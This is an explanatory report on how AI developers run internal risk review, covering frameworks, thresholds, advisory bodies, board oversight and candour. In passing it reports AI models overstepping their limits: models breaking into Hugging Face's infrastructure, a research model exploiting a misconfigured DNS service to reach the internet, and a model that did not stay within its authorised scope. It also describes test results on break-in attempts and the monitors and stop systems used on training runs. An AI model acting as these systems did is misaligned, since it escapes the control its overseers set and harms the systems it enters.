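# Internal risk review at AI developers: how decisions are made and whether confidential review is candid

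## What internal risk review decides, and what candour means

Internal risk review is how a company that builds advanced AI decides whether a model is safe enough to train further, to give to its own staff, or to release. The leading developers, among them OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), do most of this work themselves. Their staff test a model for dangerous abilities and write up the results, and senior people then decide whether to go ahead. Some governments now require part of the paperwork, and a few outside organisations see part of the evidence, but most of the reasoning stays inside the company. Outside readers usually see only a finished document and have to trust that its writers said what they thought.

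### The decisions under review

Reviewers consider several decisions besides public release, the most visible one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, covers every frontier model (a model at the leading edge of capability) that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that are a substantial advance, even if only employees will use them. A model already on sale can be reviewed again when the terms of its use change. OpenAI's examples include letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) and publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

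Internal use needs review because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models with weakened refusals, one of them unreleased, broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI later confirmed. By November OpenAI had divided a model's life into sandboxed research, use by employees and external release, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Training is coming under review too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Holding runs back causes visible delays. In August OpenAI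 had paused such training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Reviewers judge a model together with its safeguards (the filters, access limits and security controls that lower its risk), so a change to the safeguards can reopen an earlier decision. OpenAI promises to review a model again if it finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is failing. It may also relax its requirements when a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, if it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with the safeguards it has described or to track and report noteworthy departures, generally in its next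 risk report. Readers may therefore learn of a departure some months after it happened.

### Frameworks, thresholds and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which precautions, and who decides. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with one. They expect a framework to list precautions and also to justify the claim that those precautions keep risk at an acceptable level.

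Most of the process follows if-then rules. The condition is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger precautions. OpenAI uses two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" when it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI must then have strong security controls, and it must have safeguards against misuse in place before release. "Critical" covers abilities that open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. At that level, the precautions apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

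People decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, using test results as evidence. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that count as warning signs. Its advisers then weigh the results alongside everything else they know, and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. OpenAI's judgement of Astra, a model it still described as upcoming in August 2026, became firmer as it ran more evaluations. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical because, given the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

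Other thresholds leave even more to judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has two alternative tests. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is met if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, or looks set to, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the change. Test questions cannot settle the second, because someone has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without automation. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Candour matters more when a finding depends this heavily on reviewers' opinions.

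In a risk report, a developer assesses the overall risk from its models and explains its decision to proceed. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers the dangers considered, the test results, the safeguards and how well they work, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. OpenAI divides similar material between a Capabilities Report, on what a model can do, and a Safeguards Report, on the measures meant to prevent harm. Anthropic's format requires the writers to inform readers about a danger while also defending a decision to accept it.

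The frameworks date from 2023. That September, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI announced a Preparedness team and a planned framework that autumn in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, and more companies followed after a second summit, held in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and introduced risk reports. That May, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to match new law in California and the European Union. In August it began rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

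### Advising, deciding and overseeing

An advisory body studies the evidence and makes a recommendation. The decision-maker, usually the chief executive or a delegate, gives or refuses approval. An oversight body, such as a board committee, sits above or outside management and can question, delay or reverse the decision. OpenAI's 2025 framework separates these roles. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone they designate makes every final decision, and the board, which has a committee for this purpose, can reverse it. OpenAI states that the advisers have no power to "filibuster". Leadership may decide without them, so they cannot stop a launch by failing to act.

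People in each role write for a different reader. An adviser writes for an executive who may badly want to launch, and the executive answers to directors who may ask why. A blunt warning in the adviser's memo can become much weaker by the time it reaches the board, even if nobody lies.

Many companies leave the division of authority vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, taken largely from older high-risk industries, and found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Their scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with good practices but a sparse framework would score poorly.

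Banks and other large firms also divide their staff according to what risk managers call the three lines model. The first line is the people who build and run a product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists, who set limits, test, and challenge the builders. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the risk procedures work as described and reports to the board, not to management. At an AI developer, the builders are the researchers who train the model, and the checkers are the advisory body and the safety staff who test the model. The fit is loose, since a safety team that designs a filter and then reports on how well it works is both building and checking.

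An internal auditor would check whether the required tests ran before launch, whether the advisers saw all the results, and whether the summary that reached the chief executive matched what the testers had written. The auditor would not re-estimate the chance that a model helps somebody make a weapon. The check on the summary bears directly on candour, but many developers may have nobody assigned to do it. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic's policy provides for regular internal reviews of how the company carries it out, and for an outside check roughly once a year. The outside check covers whether the company followed its main procedures, but not the substance of its judgements.

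### What candour is

A reviewer is candid when what they tell the intended reader about a risk matches what they believe. In its policy, Anthropic asks for risk reports that are "direct, candid, and informative", and for outside reviewers whose incentives make them likely to be candid and unlikely to write whatever Anthropic would approve of. The policy doesn't define candour, but the passage on outside reviewers suggests that its opposite is wording chosen to please the reader.

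Suppose a reviewer has to judge how likely a new model, with its planned safeguards, is to contribute to a serious attack within a year. She privately puts the chance at 8% but writes "low" in the report.

Whether she has been candid depends on how her reader will understand "low". If the company defines "low" as anything under 10%, and the reader knows it, she has been imprecise but honest. If there is no such definition, and she knows the chief executive takes "low" to mean one in a thousand, she has left him with a figure eighty times smaller than her own. The second case is easy to imagine at a real developer. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often set their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. All twelve companies in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

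Candour is different from accuracy. A reviewer who believes the risk is 8% and writes "8%" is candid, even if the evidence best supports 1% or 30%. If she writes "low" without believing it, she is not candid, even if "low" happens to be the more accurate description. Testing accuracy requires outcomes, and one year without an incident is weak evidence about an estimate of 8%, which implies a 92% chance that nothing happens. Testing candour requires some record of what the reviewer privately believed, such as an anonymous survey or a note written before the report.

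Disclosure is another separate matter, because it concerns who can read the text. If the company published the report in full, the public would see "low" but not the 8%. A memo that gave the figure only to the chief executive would be candid but undisclosed. Authors can also be evasive without writing anything false, for instance by describing forty tests in detail but never saying how worried they are. Anthropic has tried to prevent one such evasion by committing to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

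### Confidential from whom

In a confidential review, the company withholds the reasoning and record from some audience. The term means little unless we know which audience. A developer can keep a review from other staff, the board, outside reviewers, regulators or the public, and it can share the same document with only some of them. Anthropic's arrangements for a risk report are a good example of this.

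| Audience | What Anthropic's policy provides |
|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | The final report, unredacted |
| All regular-clearance staff | A minimally redacted version |
| The board and a separate trust | The report, the decision, and the internal feedback on the report |
| Outside reviewers, when the company holds a full external review | The report, with cuts only to meet legal prohibitions or protect legal rights |
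| Regulators | Separate documents where legal duties differ from or exceed the policy |
| The public | A redacted version that discloses the existence of each cut |

One would expect to find dissent, meaning disagreement expressed to someone who could act on it, in the internal feedback. Anthropic promises to share this feedback with the people who decide and the people who oversee them, but its commitments to other staff and outside reviewers cover only the report. Ordinary employees at OpenAI have a right to less than those at Anthropic. They can request a summary of the test results and of the advisers' recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

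Outside reviewers may also hear things that they cannot repeat. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four organisations access to internal material and to conversations with its researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, published its terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may not publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. An assessor who wants an attestation for an engineer's frank remark presumably has to disclose the substance of that remark to the engineer's employer.

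Companies have reasons for secrecy unrelated to frankness. For example, a full account of how testers got round a filter on weapons questions would help others do the same. Anthropic's open-ended list of grounds for redaction includes legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy, but not protecting frank discussion among staff.

### Two rival expectations

Defenders of confidential review often argue that privacy lets people speak frankly. They say a reviewer who would write "8%" for five colleagues will write "low" if she thinks the sentence may end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, so a company that publishes everything will get bland reports and make worse decisions. Critics argue that privacy lets people avoid scrutiny. If no outsider can ask what "low" means or what evidence supports it, a reviewer can give management the answer it wants without damaging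 her reputation. Economists have modelled both effects in committees of experts.

If privacy frees people to speak candidly, the private version of a report should express more concern than the public one, or at least be more specific. If privacy shelters them from criticism, outsiders who gain access to the private version should find gaps that the authors would have fixed for a hostile reader. Both could be true of the same report, whose private version might be blunter than the public one and also sloppier.

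How candid a confidential review is depends a good deal on who cannot read it. Keeping a report from the public excludes journalists and competitors, but the chief executive still reads it, and may influence what the reviewer with the 8% estimate writes more than any other reader. Withholding her name from management might change her answer more than any redaction to the public version.

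## How a release or training decision passes through the review bodies

A tester's finding about a model usually goes through other staff before it reaches the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their review processes, which differ most in how they handle criticism. At OpenAI, a group of senior safety staff turns the evidence into one recommendation. At Anthropic, the chief executive receives the report with colleagues' comments on it, and the board later receives both.

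### OpenAI

OpenAI's rules are in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, which seems to have remained in force through the autumn of 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Axios noted that the document mostly dates from 2023. But in mid-November, Kumari still described a combination of automated tests and deeper expert assessments that matches the 2025 version, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

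Under that version, the testers use a variant of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. They run it at its highest settings with their best supporting software to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats even this result as a lower bound, since attackers may find better techniques later. The scores, and any observations that affect how to read them, go into the Capabilities Report.

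Accounts differ on who does this testing now. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) made its preparedness team responsible for identifying and measuring dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't name the team that writes the Capabilities Report, so OpenAI could completely reorganise the testers without changing its published procedure.

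The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Leadership appoints them for one-year terms. If the automated scores stayed below the warning levels, the group may conclude that the model has not crossed a threshold and recommend nothing further. It can also find that the model has crossed one, or ask for slower and more expensive tests before deciding.

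When a model crosses a threshold, staff also have to write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each one to the safeguards against it, and estimate the risk that remains. They should also mention any notable limits in their information. The group weighs all this against the model's capabilities and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can then recommend release, stronger safeguards, or a narrower release, or ask for more evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so the group also has to consider the downsides of delay.

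The group's chair makes any final decision the group needs. Suppose the group had six members, and four thought the safeguards adequate but two did not. The chair could recommend release to the chief executive, with reasons, and the chief executive might never hear about the two who disagreed. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decision and its reasoning. It does not promise to record a minority view or pass one on, so the chair would choose whether to tell the chief executive about the split.

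Besides advising, the group approves the company's threat models, which are accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm. It also makes the final decision when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. These powers come early in the process. If the group decides that the framework does not cover an updated model, nobody has to write a Capabilities Report about it.

The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. They can reject the group's advice or act without it. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but the framework doesn't require the chief executive to respond to the group's arguments or tell the public when the decision goes against its advice.

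OpenAI gives the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes", and the committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not guarantee the committee a copy of each recommendation, so its members may need to know that a recommendation exists before they can ask for it.

### Urgent decisions and training at OpenAI

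The framework has a fast track for rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for example because OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety has changed. The company can ask the Safety Advisory Group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair works with leadership on an immediate response. The framework has no similar process for speeding up a launch, but it also sets no minimum time for an ordinary review, so a fixed launch date could leave the group very little time.

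Training runs can go wrong too quickly for a committee to respond. Under the rules OpenAI described in August 2026, automated monitors watch training and evaluation runs in which its more capable models use tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something worrying. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

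OpenAI has since made it faster to stop a research workload. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an account of the company's November safety document by the Chinese technology site IT之家, a system called the Control Room can halt further output from a workload within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. If the August targets still apply, a real problem could run for about an hour after the monitors flag it, and nearly all of that time would be spent deciding whether it was real. The August rules include no stated requirement that the Safety Advisory Group consent to a pause.

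The route for slower training decisions is less clear. The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to review a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. In November, OpenAI said that its reviews between stages include written safety cases, which are structured arguments that the next step is safe enough. It said that decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and that the board's committee oversees them. This wording is weaker than the 2025 rule for deployments, which sends every covered case to the group. Read literally, it would allow a model to move from the sandbox to general use by employees without the group's review.

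### Anthropic

Anthropic's procedure, in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, centres on the risk report. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues comment on it, looking in particular for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The company will usually consult trusted outsiders too. Everything then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to train or release models. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission.

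Disagreements are less likely to get lost when the comments are sent with the report. If an engineer writes that the biology tests were too easy and the report's writers leave the passage unchanged, the objection should still reach the chief executive and then the board. If they change the passage, the board can see what prompted the change. At OpenAI, the same objection would have to be included in the Capabilities Report and then in the chair's statement of the group's view.

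However, the policy doesn't specify which staff Anthropic will ask for comments, or whether the decision-makers will read the comments in full or in summary. Nobody has to reply to a comment. The policy also has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, although it gives the decision to both. The board and the Trust normally hear about the decision only afterwards, so a director who found a serious objection in the comments would have to argue for reversing it.

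The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report when what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's models add little danger because other companies' models pose much of the same danger anyway.

Suppose Anthropic concluded that its model, even with safeguards, could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. If it went ahead because two competitors already sold models that were just as helpful, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could not approve the report alone. If they concluded instead that the safeguards kept the danger low, they could approve it themselves and would only have to inform the board and the Trust. Requiring wider approval for the argument from competitors is sensible, because a company can use it to justify almost anything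 that a rival is already doing.

But someone has to judge whether the argument plays a "major role". That is presumably the Responsible Scaling Officer, whom the policy makes responsible for judgement calls about interpretation. The officer would then be deciding whether their own approval is sufficient. The required contents of the report offer some protection. If Anthropic finds that the industry's models pose a high absolute risk, and justifies going ahead even partly by comparison with competitors, it must add material on those competitors, on the benefits of continuing, and on what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A director who saw this material in a report sent for information only could ask why it was not sent for approval.

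Competitors also affect when Anthropic must delay. If Anthropic has built a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The people who approve the risk report may therefore have to judge how far behind competitors are, and they know far less about that than about their own model.

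The timing of the reports leaves a bigger gap, because Anthropic doesn't publish one with each new model. Between reports, it promises a separate public analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and another within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy sets out steps for collecting comments on the risk report and sending them to the board, but doesn't repeat them for these analyses. It does require the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant training and release decisions.

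Anthropic could put a new model into use in the second month of a cycle without the round of criticism that a risk report would get. If an internal model poses much greater risks than its predecessors, the next report has to explain how Anthropic made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable given new information. That explanation is useful, but a colleague who thought the decision was a mistake might not get a formal chance to say so until the model had been in use for months.

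### Google DeepMind and the other large developers

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spreads review over more bodies, including a Launch Review forum, a Responsibility and Safety Council, an AGI Safety Council and an AGI Futures Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.) The evidence comes from automated safety tests and from specialist teams who attack the models by hand, and the company reports on content safety and advanced capabilities separately, as Kumari describes.

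Under the safety framework that Google DeepMind published in February 2025, an early-warning result prompts staff to draw up a response plan, which a governance body must approve. If a model has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, it can go on general release only after a governance body has found the written case for its safety adequate. The framework lists the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council as examples of bodies that might give these approvals, but it doesn't specify which of them would rule on which model.

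Other developers' policies have a similar outline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists elements that include a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the precautions are ready, and some form of internal and external oversight of whether the company carries out its policy. A company can promise both without naming anyone who could refuse a launch, and Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks were often unclear about who could do so.

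The US government has since persuaded some of these companies to add reviewers. On 3 December 2026 officials met six signatories of the Trump administration's AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the chip-maker Nvidia, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of the year, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord. The table shows where four other developers stood.

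| Developer | At the meeting of signatories? | Reviewers it agreed to there |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Internal team, external auditor, board committee |
| xAI | Yes, through its owner, SpaceX | Internal team, external auditor, board committee |
| Microsoft | Not listed | None reported |
| Amazon | Not listed | None reported |

Microsoft and Amazon may well have such reviewers under their own policies. The signatories promised that board committees would check compliance with the accord, but CNA's account doesn't mention any power for those committees to approve or refuse a particular model.

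### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was the first test of its procedure at the Critical level. The company published an unusual amount about the evidence while it was deciding, but very little about who made the decision.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, reported that test results from the previous few days, together with expert assessments, had led the company to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews such results and chooses the next step, such as deeper tests. The speed of the conclusion would fit the fast track. But OpenAI mentioned neither the group nor the fast track, so their involvement is an inference from the rules.

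Under the framework, a finding of Critical means that OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 it had no such standard, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Astra seems to have reached it before OpenAI made the update.

On 7 August OpenAI paused only those internal activities involving its Astra model that did not yet meet its new security requirements. OpenAI said that by 18 August some training and evaluation of Astra met the strictest requirements, while a significant number of other workloads were still on hold. On 28 August the company restarted a large reinforcement learning run that it had been holding back, and four days later it announced that Astra was Critical.

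Whether this complied with the halt rule depends on how the rule is read. OpenAI could argue that the rule applies to a model that has reached Critical, that in August it only suspected this, and that it had specified the controls by the time it was sure. A critic would answer that a company that suspects a model has reached Critical should stop first, and that OpenAI was writing the standard while a model, a training schedule and a launch all depended on the result. The wording of the rule supports OpenAI, but the critic's reading seems closer to the rule's purpose. Someone had to approve the new requirements as good enough to resume under, and OpenAI doesn't say in its posts who did.

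The evidence for the September finding was the kind that belongs in a Capabilities Report. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while doing it. In work led by human experts, it also built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

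OpenAI also published results on the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test inspired by the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break in in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI also runs classifiers that look for misuse and monitors that can stop the model. If refusals were the only protection, an 8.5% failure rate would be alarming. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

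Those are almost exactly the words of the finding that the framework asks the Safety Advisory Group to make. The form of the release also matches one of the group's options, recommending different conditions for deployment. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But it had announced that only a small group of testers would at first get the advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

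It is therefore reasonable to infer that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed Astra and recommended a restricted release. But OpenAI did not confirm this in its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, which use "we" throughout and name no review body. It could have published the same posts if the advisers had wanted a longer delay and the chief executive had overruled them.

The chief executive's role is easier to infer than the board committee's, because under the framework only the chief executive or a delegate can make the final decision. The committee can review a release but isn't required to, so OpenAI's release of Astra isn't evidence that the committee cleared it. None of the three posts mentions a formal clearance.

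### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company was shelving the release because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November OpenAI also wrote about holding the model back.

The reported reason fits the framework well. When a model is dangerous enough to need protection against its own misbehaviour, the Safeguards Report can rest on claims such as that the model consistently follows instructions that rule out severe harm, that people and monitoring systems would catch misbehaviour, or that the model lacks the access to do damage. A model that goes outside its authorised scope undermines the first claim, so the report has to rely on the others. OpenAI had said on 1 September that the original Astra was far more likely than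 GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within scope, so the new model fell short on a quality the company had just used to justify a release.

Several routes through the procedure could have led to the same outcome. The Safety Advisory Group could have found the safeguards insufficient and persuaded the chief executive. Leadership could have acted on the test results without waiting for the group. The team responsible for the model could have withdrawn it before anyone wrote a Safeguards Report, or the board's committee could have stepped in. It isn't clear from the published accounts which of these happened, and the difference matters for judging the process. If the advisers stopped a commercially important release, that would be good evidence that their advice counts, but a withdrawal by the model's own team would show nothing about the advisers.

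On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a misconfigured DNS service (the system that translates internet names into addresses) and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The report about GPT-6.1 Astra came out during the halt. The incident may have made executives less willing to take a risk on the new model, but that is a guess.

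OpenAI's rules on publication make a case like this hard to follow from outside. The company promises to publish test results and its reasoning for major deployments, but the promise doesn't cover a model it never deploys. The outside evaluators it brought in under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* may see more, since they are to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Everyone else has a public record with many more approvals than refusals, although refusals would most likely show the advisers' influence, if they had any.

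## How independent the review bodies are

Developers publish few of their review bodies' refusals, so outsiders usually have to judge a body's independence from how the company set it up. They can ask who appoints, removes and pays its members, and whether those members own shares in the company. They can also ask whether the body can stop a decision, and whether it learns things that management has not chosen to tell it.

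A review body can pass most of these tests and still be ineffective if management controls the information it receives. A committee of outsiders who own no shares might be able to veto any launch, but get all its information from a ten-page summary written by the chief executive's staff. If a tester put the risk at 8% and the staff wrote "low" in the summary, the committee would probably approve the launch. OpenAI's board had a similar problem in 2023.

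### What OpenAI's directors did not know in 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the whole company. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and its independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI. On 17 November it removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. He returned within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. His removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

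In a 2024 interview on The TED AI Show podcast, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

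*The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, gives two more examples involving the Deployment Safety Board, through which OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, jointly approved releases. In late 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, which the company was preparing to release. Toner asked for the paperwork and found an approval for only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. The independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting, in which neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it. When the New York Times published a similar account in 2024, Microsoft disputed it but later acknowledged that the test had gone ahead without the review.

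Bret Taylor, who became chair of OpenAI's board after the dispute, replied to Toner by citing an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm concluded that the directors had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This finding is about the directors' motives. It doesn't contradict their examples, because a missing approval that nobody mentions is the kind of thing that would destroy trust.

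In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive, described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. Hiding the memo from Altman probably made it franker, but it also meant that nobody who knew the other side of the story could correct it before the directors acted.

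### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, OpenAI announced its next oversight body, a Safety and Security Committee of four directors that would make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who could therefore help write advice to the board about his own decisions. Fortune (2024) pointed out that he had dismantled the company's AI safety team only weeks earlier. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the committee later, when OpenAI still listed Altman as a member.

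That September, OpenAI turned the group into an independent oversight committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Kolter as chair and three other directors as members: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Altman was no longer a member. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But company leadership would brief it on the test results. OpenAI also promised "regular engagement" with the safety and security teams, but did not promise that the committee would meet them without executives present.

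The committee got firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, which develops and sells the models. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments, including that the committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

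OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) goes further, promising the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. This could be much stronger than a power to halt, because the company would have to wait for the committee's approval instead of going ahead until the committee objects. But the memorandum leaves the details to a contract between the nonprofit and the company. It also describes the right as consistent with existing practice, and OpenAI's published framework did not make releases wait for the committee's consent.

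The committee's members are directors of the Foundation, whose board gave the committee its powers in a written resolution in September 2024. The board could presumably change those powers, but it must give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change. It also appoints and can remove the company's directors. The two boards overlap, and Taylor chairs both. To limit the overlap, OpenAI agreed that the committee's chair would not be a company director. Delaware also required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board.

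In September 2026, weeks before that deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he and Kolter appear to satisfy Delaware's condition. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a nonprofit that also works on alignment. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

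Christiano's past employment counts somewhat against his independence, but his public statements are evidence for it, because a company looking for a compliant director would be unlikely to choose someone with his views. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also thinks outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

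Financial independence is harder to check. The terms that the two states published set no rules on committee members' pay or on whether they may own shares in OpenAI Group. A member with shares could lose money by halting a major release. A member without shares might still worry that a halt would hurt the Foundation, which has a large stake in the company and funds charitable work. The states required the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security matters. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that has pressed for stronger nonprofit control, called this "a critical foundational requirement". It would be difficult to enforce, because a director who is worried about the share price can give another reason for a decision.

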